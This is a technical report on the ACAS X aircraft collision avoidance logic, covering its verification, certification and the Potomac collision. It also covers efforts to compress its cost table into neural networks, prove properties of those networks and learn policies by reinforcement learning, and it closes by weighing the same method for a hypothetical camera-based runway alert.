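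The method also produces the most probable way for an event to happen. In one case with a pilot who reacted at once, the equipped aircraft started 1,000 ft below the other and climbed at 2,500 ft/min. It was on course to pass more than 800 ft above, so the system did not alert. With 22 seconds left, the other aircraft also started to climb, and the gap stopped closing. Seven seconds later the equipped aircraft was 50 ft above it, and the system ordered a descent. At that moment the other aircraft began to slow its climb and then descend too, and the two ended 100 ft apart. The researchers found it encouraging that an NMAC with an attentive pilot needed two badly timed changes by the other aircraft.

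They also looked for split advisories, in which the system ends an RA and then issues another. In their example, the system told a crew descending at 2,500 ft/min to climb, then ended that advisory after two seconds. A second later it told them to descend, and then to descend faster. The cost table could not discourage this, because the state contains no record of an advisory once it has ended. The 2013 development version used an online cost to discourage split advisories.

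Another check concerned states in which the system gives no advisory although an NMAC is likely. When both aircraft are level and less than 100 ft apart in altitude, this version gives none for about the last 12 seconds. The highest probability of reaching any such state was 0.3%. Giving no advisory is rational if an instruction can no longer help, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou point out that a pilot may take the silence to mean there is no danger.

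Model checking covers every case in the model, but here the model was essentially the one used to design the logic, including its random accelerations, so the calculation cannot reveal that real aircraft or pilots behave differently from it. It can reveal a cost that has an unwanted effect or a grid that is too coarse. For example, a finer altitude grid lowered the calculated risk more than a finer grid for vertical speeds did.

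### Proofs about manoeuvring aircraft

A safety proof does not need probabilities. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, write that checking the cost table directly is infeasible because its grid of more than 29 million cells would give at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead prove that a region is safe. In the earlier proofs, this meant that an aircraft starting inside the region never has an NMAC if it follows its advisory in any permitted way. Researchers can then check whether ACAS X's advisories keep the aircraft inside such a region.

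For example, two aircraft might be flying level at the same altitude when one is instructed to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The pilot reacts after five seconds, and the aircraft, accelerating at a quarter of a g, takes about three more seconds to reach that climb rate. It reaches 100 ft above its starting altitude between 10 and 11 seconds after the alert. If the other aircraft stays level, the safe region consists of alerts given at least 11 seconds before the two come within 500 ft horizontally.

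The earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, which excludes most of the failures that the stress tests found. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. Within set limits, the other pilot may change vertical speed or, in one model, turn. Their proofs give conditions under which the pilot of the equipped aircraft has a manoeuvre that prevents an NMAC whatever the other pilot does.

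The limits are essential because safety cannot be proved if the other aircraft can outmanoeuvre the equipped one. The conclusion is also weaker than in the earlier proofs, because a successful manoeuvre can exist even if some pilots who obey the advisory do not fly it. The proof does not include probability either, so a system could satisfy it and still alert far too often.

### Scripted flights and ordinary ones

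According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS Xa went through two major developmental flight tests, in which the team flew 279 scripted encounters. They used the data mainly to check the simulation tools against real flight and update them. Pilots also commented on the alerts, and the flights exposed several performance problems that the team then had to correct.

Scripted flight trials can't establish a risk ratio, because the scripts have to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times, which excludes the encounters that matter most. Even 279 encounters without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than about 1% of encounters like them.

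In the second kind of trial, the system flies in ordinary traffic. The operational evaluation of ACAS Xa lasted nine months, covered flights across the United States, and led to changes in the TA logic and further adjustments to the tracker. RTCA's committee received the final briefing in March 2017.

Katz and colleagues do not describe the faults in detail, but it makes sense that the trial revealed problems in these two areas. Simulations of collision risk concentrate on RAs, and the simulated crews in the stress tests ignored TAs. The tracker depends on real transponder replies, which simulators imitate with simplified error models. A 2011 model, for example, left out lasting errors in bearing.

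Ordinary flying also produces far more TAs than RAs. At the European rate of one RA per 7,259 flight hours, an aircraft that flew ten hours a day for nine months would probably receive none. The US rate is probably higher, but a trial of this length still provides much more evidence about how the system tracks and announces harmless traffic than about whether it prevents collisions.

The trial of TCAS with airlines in the 1980s similarly revealed several surveillance problems and led to changes in alerting, such as raising the altitude below which the system withholds alerts.

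### From a standard to an aircraft

RTCA accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018, five years after the first flight test. The approvals since then came from several bodies:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September–October 2018 | RTCA and EUROCAE adopt the standard for ACAS Xa and Xo |
| September 2019 | Both publish a first set of changes |
| November 2022 | ICAO's international standards admit ACAS Xa alongside TCAS II version 7.1 |
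| June 2023 | Both publish the revised standard, DO-385A in the United States and ED-256A in Europe |
| March 2025 | European law permits ACAS Xa |

RTCA and EUROCAE develop the standard jointly, with regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions of pilots and controllers. The design team reports its simulation results to their committees, which also discuss evaluations by outsiders. The standard includes the logic, written in the programming language Julia. Manufacturers implement this code and the cost table, so every ACAS Xa unit should choose its advisories the same way.

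*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* became applicable on 3 November 2022. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission had first reviewed the proposal in March 2020 and then given member states six months to comment.

A standard alone does not allow anyone to install the equipment. In the United States, the FAA's Technical Standard Order C219 sets the requirements for ACAS Xa and Xo units, as order C119e does for TCAS II. A manufacturer must then obtain approval to install its unit on each type of aircraft. Pilots and controllers also need procedures and training, but most of these can stay the same because the cockpit instructions hardly change.

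EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, drafted the European rules with the FAA and with help from EUROCONTROL. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) took effect on 10 March 2025. Turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers must have either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, so no airline has to switch to ACAS Xa.

A month later, EUROCONTROL wrote that it was unclear when manufacturers would offer the equipment or when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. Some components still lacked regulatory approval. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide carried TCAS II.

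Replacement may be slow even when the equipment is available. Aircraft with TCAS II version 6.04a, which dates from 1993, can still fly in US airspace, except at cruising heights with reduced vertical spacing. An airline that switches to ACAS Xa can expect its crews to receive fewer RAs without waiting for others to switch. But for two equipped airliners whose crews comply, the European validation found almost no difference in safety, so an airline has little reason to replace a working unit early.

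Although each revision of the logic took only weeks, more than eleven years passed between the first flight test and permission in Europe.

The alert reductions of 50 to 60% come from simulations. ACAS Xa reports its RAs as TCAS II does, so once enough aircraft carry it, ground radar data can show whether the reductions hold in service. A fair comparison would need to cover the same routes and kinds of aircraft, since the first airlines to install ACAS Xa may not be typical.

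### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac river in Washington, D.C. It was the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in nine years. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, held a hearing that July, and FlightGlobal reported the testimony about what other systems would have done.

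Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, said that the jet's crew would have received only a TA from either TCAS or ACAS Xa. Both systems withhold RAs near the ground, and to get one "you'd have to lower the inhibits". In ACAS X the inhibit is an infinite online cost, so no level of risk overrides it.

Lowering the inhibits would have drawbacks. Near the ground an aircraft has little or no room to descend, and around airports many aircraft pass close to each other on purpose. The designers of TCAS raised the limit after trials in airline service, so lowering it would probably bring back some of the alerts they wanted to remove.

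The FAA also simulated the accident with a prototype of ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, on the Army aircraft. Its crew would have received a TA 73 seconds before the collision. Suchy said that this significantly reduced the collision risk without any change to TCAS or ACAS Xa.

The longest time threshold for a TA in TCAS II is 48 seconds, so 73 seconds is an early warning. It would have given the helicopter crew time to look for the jet and ask the controller about it, but they could have mistaken another aircraft for the jet. A system that warns so early near a busy airport may also warn of many aircraft that pass safely. A simulation of one accident cannot show how many, and the number matters because crews who hear a TA on every flight along the river may stop looking for the traffic. Suchy's programme also funded ACAS Xr, so an independent test on ordinary helicopter flights would be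 better evidence.

At the same hearing, Wes Olson of Lincoln Laboratory said that ACAS X copes better with aircraft that manoeuvre unexpectedly. FlightGlobal suggests that this might have helped in 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board missed each other by a few metres near Shizuoka. The crew of one had followed a controller's instruction instead of their RA. In the European validation, ACAS Xa cut the risk by 47% when one of two crews ignored its RAs, which supports Olson's claim. This advantage exists only where the system can issue RAs, which it could not do over the Potomac.

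A year after the collision, none of the bills in the US Congress that would have pressed the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X had become law. Which version aircraft carry would matter more than how many are equipped. According to Suchy, ACAS Xa on airliners would not have produced an RA in this accident, and the earlier warning came from equipping the helicopter. Small aircraft also collide far more often than airliners. Katz and colleagues put the US rate for general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, at about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the worldwide rate for jet airliners.

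## Replacing the cost table with a neural network

Some of the tools used to design ACAS X rely on machine learning, but the logic that determines when to alert does not. A project page of the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center is therefore only partly right to describe ACAS X as a family of systems that "use machine learning to optimize traffic alerts".

The designers wrote the model and costs behind that logic themselves, and the same model and costs always give the same table. The dynamic programming that computes the table uses no radar recordings. The table and the online costs don't change during flight, only when someone installs a new version.

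Data enter the design of ACAS X during testing and tuning. Researchers fitted the encounter models to radar tracks, and the automatic searches for better costs fit a statistical approximation to simulation results. Both are machine learning in a broad sense, and both happen on the ground. They shape the logic indirectly, through a few dozen adjustable numbers, because the team kept the costs that did well on these encounters. The first neural network described below had about 600,000 adjustable numbers.

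As with a learned system, nobody wrote down ACAS X's behaviour, and some of it was surprising. But engineers could trace the unexpected lack of alerts at equal altitude to an assumption about random accelerations, whereas odd behaviour in a trained network may just come from a poor fit to part of the data.

### Compressing the table

Researchers first turned to networks to save memory. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed the horizontal table of ACAS Xu, which is used to choose between "clear of conflict" (no advisory) and weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5° or 3° per second. The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million states with five scores each, which still take more than 2 GB. They estimated that older certified avionics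 could hold less than 120 MB, and certifying newer hardware is slow and expensive.

Table size also limits what designers can try. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) needed a finer grid of speeds for an experimental logic that tells pilots to speed up or slow down, so they lengthened the time step from one second to ten to keep the problem manageable.

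A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It passes its inputs, here the seven state variables, through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using its own weights, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the parameters until a measure of error, the loss, is small. The parameters in Julian and colleagues' network take up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

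The usual loss is the average squared difference between the network's scores and the table's. It gives accurate scores but often the wrong advisory, because in many states the best two advisories score almost the same and a tiny error reverses their order. A network trained only to name the best advisory would avoid this, but ACAS Xu needs the scores themselves, to average them over the belief state and combine them across several intruders. Julian and colleagues therefore kept the squared error and multiplied it by a factor whenever the network scores the best advisory too low or another one too high. The factor is four times larger for the best advisory, because there are four others.

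In an invented example with two advisories, the factors are 8 and 2, and the highest score is best:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Squared error | Loss with factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −1.00 | −1.10 | – | – |
| Network A | −1.08 | −1.05 | 0.0089 | 0.0562 |
| Network B | −0.92 | −1.15 | 0.0089 | 0.0089 |

Both networks are equally accurate, but network A would advise a turn where the table gives no advisory. With the ordinary loss, the trained network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. With the factors, it kept 90–94%. It then differed from the table in only 2% of states, because most states call for no advisory. Decision trees, another compact way to store the table, differed from it in over 6% of states even at 100 MB.

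The network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table, which matters when an old computer has to handle up to 30 intruders every second. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. Only one of them runs for each state, and the set was 3% faster than the table. They compared it with a revised table in 10 million simulated encounters:

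| Version | NMACs per million encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 185 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.0% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 156 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.5% |
| After also training with online costs | 145 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.0% |

The first attempt alerted 15% less often than the table, but it had 25% more NMACs and 76% more reversals. As the copy improved, the alert rate rose back towards the table's, so most of the reduction came from copying error. The final networks still alert 3% less often than the table and reverse 16% more often. They have two fewer NMACs per million, a difference small enough to be chance.

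The jump came from a penalty that stops the system from ending an advisory while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. At the edge of that region, the score for "clear of conflict" drops from about zero to −15 or lower. A network produces a continuous function, so it cannot fit this drop well, and trying to do so also made its scores less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back with a short formula after the network ran.

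The loss can widen the gap between the network's scores so much that online costs no longer change the advisory as intended. Suppose the table scores "clear of conflict" at −1.0 and a strong left turn at −1.3. An online cost of 0.5 on "clear of conflict" lowers its score to −1.5, so the system chooses the turn. If the loss has pushed the network's scores apart to −0.9 and −1.6, the same online cost lowers "clear of conflict" to −1.4, and the system gives no alert. The remedy was to add the online costs to the table before working out which advisory the network should rank first.

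With compression, the team can still tune the costs as before, by choosing them, computing a table and simulating it. It then has to train the networks, which takes about a day on four graphics processors, and simulate again to check them. The online costs become less convenient, because a designer who changes one after training can't be sure the networks will respond as the table would.

Cone, Owen and colleagues write in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) that the compressed network could not run once a second, as ACAS X requires, and that avionics therefore still use the table. This claim fits the single large network but not the 45 small ones. Owen is an author of both papers, so the 2022 paper may reflect trials on real hardware, but it gives no figures.

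### Proofs about the networks

A computer can read every entry in a table, but a network also gives answers for inputs between the grid points, and simulation samples only some of its possible inputs. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), including Julian and Kochenderfer, set out to prove statements about all the inputs in a region, using 45 ACAS Xu networks as their test case.

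One of their properties, in plain words, is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. To prove it, the program looks for a counterexample, an input where the other aircraft is directly ahead and "clear of conflict" gets the best score. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

The question is difficult because each unit is either on (it passes its sum through) or off (it outputs zero). For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can settle the question. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, only after it has repaired the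 same unit five times. It also tracks the range each unit's sum can take. If the sum must lie between 0.2 and 3 throughout the region, the unit is always on and needs no split. Reluplex often needed to split on only about a tenth of the units.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
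| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

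Properties 6, 9 and 10 also held, each on a single network. Property 5 took more than five hours to prove, and property 6 took about 50.

The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, a state in which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory and so may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was therefore a poor description of what the designers wanted. A proof cannot show whether a property is the right one, so writing properties takes the same kind of judgement as choosing costs.

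Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, so its answers are not guaranteed to be correct. The networks it checked also have 50 units in each layer, whereas those in the compression paper have 45, so the proofs do not apply to the networks in the table of simulation results.

These networks became a standard test for verification programs because they are small, come from a real application, and have properties that are easy to state. An annual competition began in 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools a year later in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. ACAS Xu was one of 24 benchmarks in the main track, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Some of these questions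 originally took days to answer, and some went unanswered. The organisers also added two new sets of ACAS Xu problems in a format that can express relations between several networks or several runs of one. Researchers still cite the early proofs as a reason for optimism. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), on a verification framework for convolutional networks, takes them as a sign that the technique could work on real networks.

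The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But it classifies images, and its properties concern small changes to particular pictures, while the ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of flight.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong too. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and some benchmarks have answers known in advance. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced the second-placed tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Rounding also remains a problem, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic and an aircraft's computer rounds. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules because a small tolerance could make a proof and a counterexample to the same property both count as correct.

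Even a flawless proof would not give an alert rate, because that rate depends on how often traffic produces each input, and the proof treats all inputs in its region alike. A network that ordered a strong right turn in every state would satisfy properties 3, 4 and 5 and alert in every encounter. A property can forbid certain alerts in a region, as property 7 does, but it does not limit how many occur outside that region.

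The proofs also cover a single output of the network alone, whereas the advisory a pilot receives depends on the belief state, the online costs and earlier advisories. For much the same reason, none of the ten properties shows that following the advisories prevents a collision, and *Reluplex* leaves that question to later work. The extra reversals in the first set of 45 networks were found in simulation.

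### Learning the policy from simulated encounters

Cone and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator by deep reinforcement learning, without using a cost table. ACAS Xu uses separate tables for vertical and horizontal advisories because a single table would take up terabytes. Cone and colleagues' network has nine outputs, one for each combination of climb, descend or neither with left, right or neither, so it can compare a climb with a turn directly.

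The method uses the same recursion as dynamic programming, with rewards (negative costs) in place of costs. After each simulated second, the training moves the network's score for the action it took towards a target:

target = r + Q′(s′, a\*), where a\* = argmaxₐ Q(s′, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that followed, Q is the network and Q′ is a second copy of it. One copy picks the next action and the other scores it, because using one network for both tends to overestimate the value of the chosen action. Suppose the reward for alerting is −0.0007 and the best action in the next state has a score of −0.0200. The target for alerting is then −0.0207. If the network currently scores alerting at −0.0300, training raises that score slightly. Dynamic programming averages over all possible next states, whereas here the simulator supplies one next state at a time and training averages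 over many such samples.

The rewards assign a cost of 1 to an NMAC and smaller costs to alerting, reversing an advisory and ending one. Without the cost for ending an advisory, the network could end one and issue the opposite a second later to avoid the reversal cost.

Cone and colleagues tuned the three smaller costs with a surrogate search of the kind used for ACAS Xo. For each setting they trained networks and simulated them in 50,000 encounters, half of which would have ended in an NMAC without a system. They then compared each measure with its value for ACAS Xu:

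score = (R² − 1) / 2, where R = measured value / ACAS Xu value

Lower scores are better. A measure at twice the ACAS Xu value scores 1.5 and one at half the value scores −0.375, so the penalty for a shortfall is larger than the reward for an equal gain. The search minimised a weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on the alert rate, 15% on reversals and 5% on NMACs. The heavy weight on alerts was necessary because many trained networks avoided NMACs by alerting in almost every encounter. One cause may be the training encounters, about 40% of which lead to an NMAC if the aircraft does nothing. Cone and colleagues suggest varying that share. Dynamic programming has no such setting because it calculates a value for every state, however rare.

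A more serious difficulty was that the same costs did not always produce the same behaviour. Training starts from random parameters and draws random examples, so Cone and colleagues trained three networks for each setting and kept the best. These are the alert rates for the three settings with the best scores:

| Setting | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 27% | 22% | 19% |
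| Second | 19% | 92% | 32% |
| Third | 42% | 100% | 100% |

The surrogate search expects a region with widely varying results to be worth exploring, so it kept returning to the unstable settings. The researchers overrode it with settings chosen by hand, along lines between good points or close around them. After 147 settings, they chose the one with the best score, which was also fairly stable:

| System | Probability of an NMAC | Alerts | Reversals |
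|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original costs | 0.0062 | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network, tuned costs | 0.0024 | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.00098 | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning cut the network's NMACs by 61% and its reversals by 75%, but raised its alerts by 35%. The tuned network was still worse than the tables on all three measures, with about 2.4 times as many NMACs. The comparison also favors the network, because it uses the same encounters as the tuning. These probabilities can't be plain shares of the 50,000 encounters. If half the encounters would end in an NMAC without alerts, and ACAS Xu alerted in only a fifth of all encounters, far more than one in a thousand would still end in an NMAC. Cone and colleagues presumably weighted each encounter by how common it is in real traffic.

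After replacing the table with a learned policy, the researchers still tuned the system by choosing costs, simulating encounters and measuring the results, and they used the same measures. Each trial needed much more computing time. Training took about six hours for every setting, and the network took 41 times as long as the tables to simulate an encounter. To speed up the tuning, the researchers switched off a function that looks ahead for future conflicts and restored it for the final test, so they tuned a slightly different system from the one they tested.

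These results match the 2025 conclusion by Katz and colleagues that techniques such as deep reinforcement learning are often brittle and need careful tuning to produce safe logic. This was an early attempt with only three adjustable costs, so more computing power or better training methods might still close the gap to ACAS Xu.

The policy plots showed a fault that the three measures had missed. With an intruder 10,000 ft directly ahead, the tuned network selects a right turn and a descent at once. Cone and colleagues would prefer a single manoeuvre first and a combined one only if that fails, so they propose adding a cost for combined manoeuvres. The ACAS X team reduced climbs and descents in a similar way, by adding a cost based on the size of the change. They could compute the new table and see exactly what effect the added cost had. With a learned policy, researchers would have to train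 several networks at each setting to separate the effect of the cost from random variation between training runs.

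## Does the method carry over to alerts from learned models?

The networks trained on ACAS X's costs took a handful of numbers as input, such as distance and speed. Many learned models that could drive a cockpit alert take much richer inputs, such as images. Suppose a forward camera films the runway during the last minute of an approach, and a neural network estimates from each image the probability that an aircraft or vehicle is on the runway. If the probability is high enough, the system alerts the crew to go around (break off the landing and climb away). This system is hypothetical, but EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers a related one for visual landing guidance, which the agency studied with the company Daedalean.

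The camera's designers could base its alerts on expected cost and tune the costs in simulation, as the ACAS X team did. The argument for copying the method depends on seven premises that more or less held for ACAS X, but some of them fit the camera much better than others.

### Alerting on a single probability

The simplest version of the rule covers one image and one decision:

Alert if p · H · r > c

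Here p is the probability of a collision if nobody acts, H is the harm of a collision, r is the share of that harm that an alert averts, and c is the cost of an alert. With H = 1, r = 0.8 and c = 0.01, the system alerts when p exceeds 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125, or 1 in 80. At p = 0.02, not alerting has an expected cost of 0.02. Alerting has an expected cost of 0.014, which is 0.01 for the alert plus 0.004 for the fifth of the expected harm that it does not avert. The system should therefore alert.

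Suppose the network outputs 0.005 when the true probability is 0.02. The system calculates the benefit of an alert as 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, which is less than the alert's cost, so it does not alert. Of 1,000 approaches like this, 20 would end in a collision, compared with four if the system alerted every time.

If the network always reports a quarter of the true probability, the designers can correct for it without touching the network. They lower the cost of an alert to 0.0025, and the system then alerts at a reported 0.0031, which corresponds to a true 0.0125. ACAS X's tuned costs probably absorbed some errors in its model in the same way. The correction fails when the error depends on conditions. Suppose the network is accurate by day but reports a quarter of the true probability at dusk:

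| Cost of an alert | True probability that triggers an alert by day | At dusk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Whichever cost the designers choose, the threshold is wrong by a factor of four in one of the two conditions.

The rule therefore needs a calibrated network. Of the approaches to which the network assigns a 2% chance of collision, about 2% should end in a collision if nobody acts. This has to hold separately for dusk, rain and snow, and at very low probabilities. Engineers often grade a classifier by how often its most likely answer is right, but that measure doesn't distinguish 0.5% from 2%, because the most likely answer is "clear" in both cases.

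### Waiting for another image

The p in the rule is the probability that the runway will be occupied at touchdown, but the network estimates only whether it is occupied now. At a busy airport, the previous arrival is often still on the runway when the next aircraft is a minute away, but it has nearly always left by the time the next one lands. To get p from the network's output, the designers need a model of how traffic moves on runways, just as ACAS X needs a model of how aircraft climb and descend.

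Planning over several images can also change the decision. Suppose the probability that the runway will be occupied at touchdown is 0.02, and another image will arrive in two seconds. The network will flag this second image with probability 0.9 if the runway is going to be occupied and 0.05 if it is going to be clear. Waiting lowers the share of harm that an alert averts from 0.8 to 0.75. These are the results for 1,000 such approaches:

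| Choice | Alerts | Collisions | Expected cost per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 20 | 0.0200 |
| Alert now | 1,000 | 4 | 0.0140 |
| Wait, then alert if the network flags the second image | 67 | 6.5 | 0.0072 |

The one-step rule would alert now. Waiting halves the expected cost and removes 93% of the alerts, but leads to 2.5 more collisions. ACAS X does something similar when it gives no alert for a few seconds about an aircraft at the same altitude.

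The gain from waiting depends on the second image adding new information. A network that misses a grey aircraft on wet concrete will probably miss it again two seconds later. If the network flags an occupied runway only 30% of the time in such cases but the system assumes 90%, waiting has an expected cost of 0.016, and alerting now would have been better. A system designed to treat successive images as independent will wait too often. Persistent bearing errors in TCAS cause the same kind of overconfidence, but engineers understand those errors far better than the mistakes of a vision network.

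### Few variables describe the hazard

Dynamic programming was feasible for ACAS X because five variables describe a vertical encounter well enough. The camera system's decision looks simpler. It has only one instruction to give, and four variables would probably suffice: the time to touchdown, the obstacle's position along the runway, the obstacle's speed and the status of the alert. With 60, 31, 21 and 3 values respectively, these variables give about 117,000 states, compared with 8.7 million in the 2011 version of ACAS X.

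But the hard part comes before the table is used, when the network has to extract the obstacle's position and speed from an image containing millions of values. The designers of ACAS X could describe a bearing error with a bell curve, but the network's mistakes may depend on the angle of the sun, an unfamiliar paint scheme or rain on the lens, and none of these is a variable in the table.

ACAS X offers a partial answer, because its table is also separate from its sensors. Holland and colleagues write that it can accept any surveillance system that meets certain performance criteria. These include optical and infrared sensors, which unmanned aircraft need to avoid traffic that has no transponder. Katz and colleagues concede that such sensors can be difficult to model, but they want engineers to assess what the sensors can detect and derive requirements from that. With a small table for the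 camera, designers could work out how often the network may miss an aircraft at 30 seconds, or how long a mistake may last, before the alerts become unsafe. They would still have to check separately whether a given network meets those limits, which is most of the work.

### A separate model can test the system

The ACAS X team could accept the table's random accelerations because they tuned and tested the whole system on encounters from a different model. Stroeve reports in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* that one such model was based on 5.8 million encounters from 180 radars over 90 days. Holland and colleagues also checked safety with a European encounter model, and the later validation on European traffic confirmed most of the gains, though they were smaller.

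A separate model does not guarantee a fair test if the designers keep tuning against it. Stroeve describes a cost function that grew from a few penalties to considerably more, some applying only at particular vertical separations and closing speeds. Each added term gives the designers another way to fit the logic to the simulations.

An independent model is harder to get for the camera. If engineers train an image generator on the same recordings as the network, and those recordings contain no snow, neither the training nor the test includes snow. Simulating the network's errors would be better than simulating the pictures. The engineers would run the finished network on recordings held out of training and measure how long its errors last and how they vary with distance, light and weather. They would then add errors with the same pattern to simulated approaches, much as Stroeve adds altimeter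 errors to simulated encounters. But they cannot measure errors on an obstacle that nobody has filmed. Encounter modellers have a similar problem with new types of aircraft, for which, according to Katz and colleagues, they must rely on expert knowledge.

The rarity of the event is easier to deal with. Suppose one approach in 10,000 would end on an occupied runway. A million simulated approaches would then contain only about 100 dangerous ones. Importance sampling, which researchers also use to estimate collision risk, produces more of them and corrects for the excess afterwards. The engineers could simulate an occupied runway in half of the approaches and count each of these as 0.0002 of an approach, because 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The correction is only as accurate as the 1 in 10,000 figure, which someone has to estimate from real incidents.

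### People agree on what to measure

The costs in ACAS X were never agreed, but its developers could use agreed measures from TCAS, including the NMAC, the risk ratio and a list of what pilots find annoying. Even these measures are not entirely settled, since researchers have proposed a smaller NMAC volume for small unmanned aircraft.

The camera's designers would first have to define the event. They might count every landing in which the aircraft crosses the start of the runway while something else is on it. That definition treats a jet turning off at the far end, two miles away, the same as a fuel truck in the touchdown zone. A stricter definition might leave out an aircraft that stops just before the turn-off. Until an outside body sets the definition, each company can choose the one that suits its product.

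This is a reason to convene a committee early, and the committee could build on existing measures. The risk ratio and the rate of alerts in approaches that were safe anyway both carry over directly. The ACAS X team's measure of disruption needs only a small change. The cost of an alert should rise as the aircraft descends, because a go-around from 1,000 ft is routine, while one from 50 ft demands much more of the crew. If c is 0.01 at 1,000 ft and 0.03 at 50 ft, and r stays at 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.0125 to 0.0375. In practice r would fall too, because less time remains, and the threshold would rise further.

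### Recordings include ordinary flights

The camera may meet this premise better than ACAS X did. The recordings used to tune ACAS X contained only encounters in which TCAS had alerted, whereas every landing can provide a recording for the camera. An airline could run the system for months with its voice switched off and log each alert it would have given.

The log would measure alerts per landing, which is what crews notice. Engineers usually report errors per image, and the two rates can differ enormously. At ten images a second, a 40-second approach contains 400 images. If the network wrongly flags one image in 1,000, and the errors are independent, 33% of landings contain at least one false flag. If the errors come in long runs, far fewer landings are affected, but each false flag lasts longer. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses the general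 problem of how to connect the measures engineers use to grade a model with a safety assessment that starts from the whole aircraft.

To show with 95% confidence that the system gives fewer than one unnecessary alert per 10,000 landings, the designers would need about 30,000 landings without one. Fifty aircraft that each land four times a day would get there in five months. But if the runway is dangerously occupied on one approach in 10,000, those landings would include only about three dangerous ones. The recordings would therefore be good evidence of how often the system alerts needlessly, but almost no use for estimating how often it misses a danger. The ACAS X team had the same gap and filled it with modelled encounters. For the camera, engineers could film trucks and aircraft on closed runways in different weather, at much greater expense per example.

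### An existing system sets the bar

Because ACAS X had to match TCAS on every measure, nobody had to decide how many collisions or needless alerts are acceptable in absolute terms, a question the developers might never have settled. The work the camera would do is currently done by crews who look out of the window and controllers who keep the runway clear, so there is no existing alert rate for it to match. Someone therefore has to set a tolerable number of needless go-arounds, and airlines, pilots and regulators may each choose a different one.

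The lack of a predecessor is less of a problem for measuring safety, because the risk ratio compares having a system with having none. The first TCAS had no earlier system to be compared with either. To estimate the risk without a system, researchers could put crews in a simulator, place an aircraft on the runway and count how often the crews notice it in time.

The result would also change the rule. If the crew would have gone around anyway, the alert averts nothing, so p should be the probability that the runway is occupied and the crew have not noticed. Suppose crews notice 90% of obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog. If the runway has a 0.02 probability of being occupied, p is 0.002 in clear weather, well below the threshold of 0.0125, and 0.016 in fog, above the threshold. The system would alert mostly when the crew can't see the runway, but an ordinary camera can't see it well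 then either.

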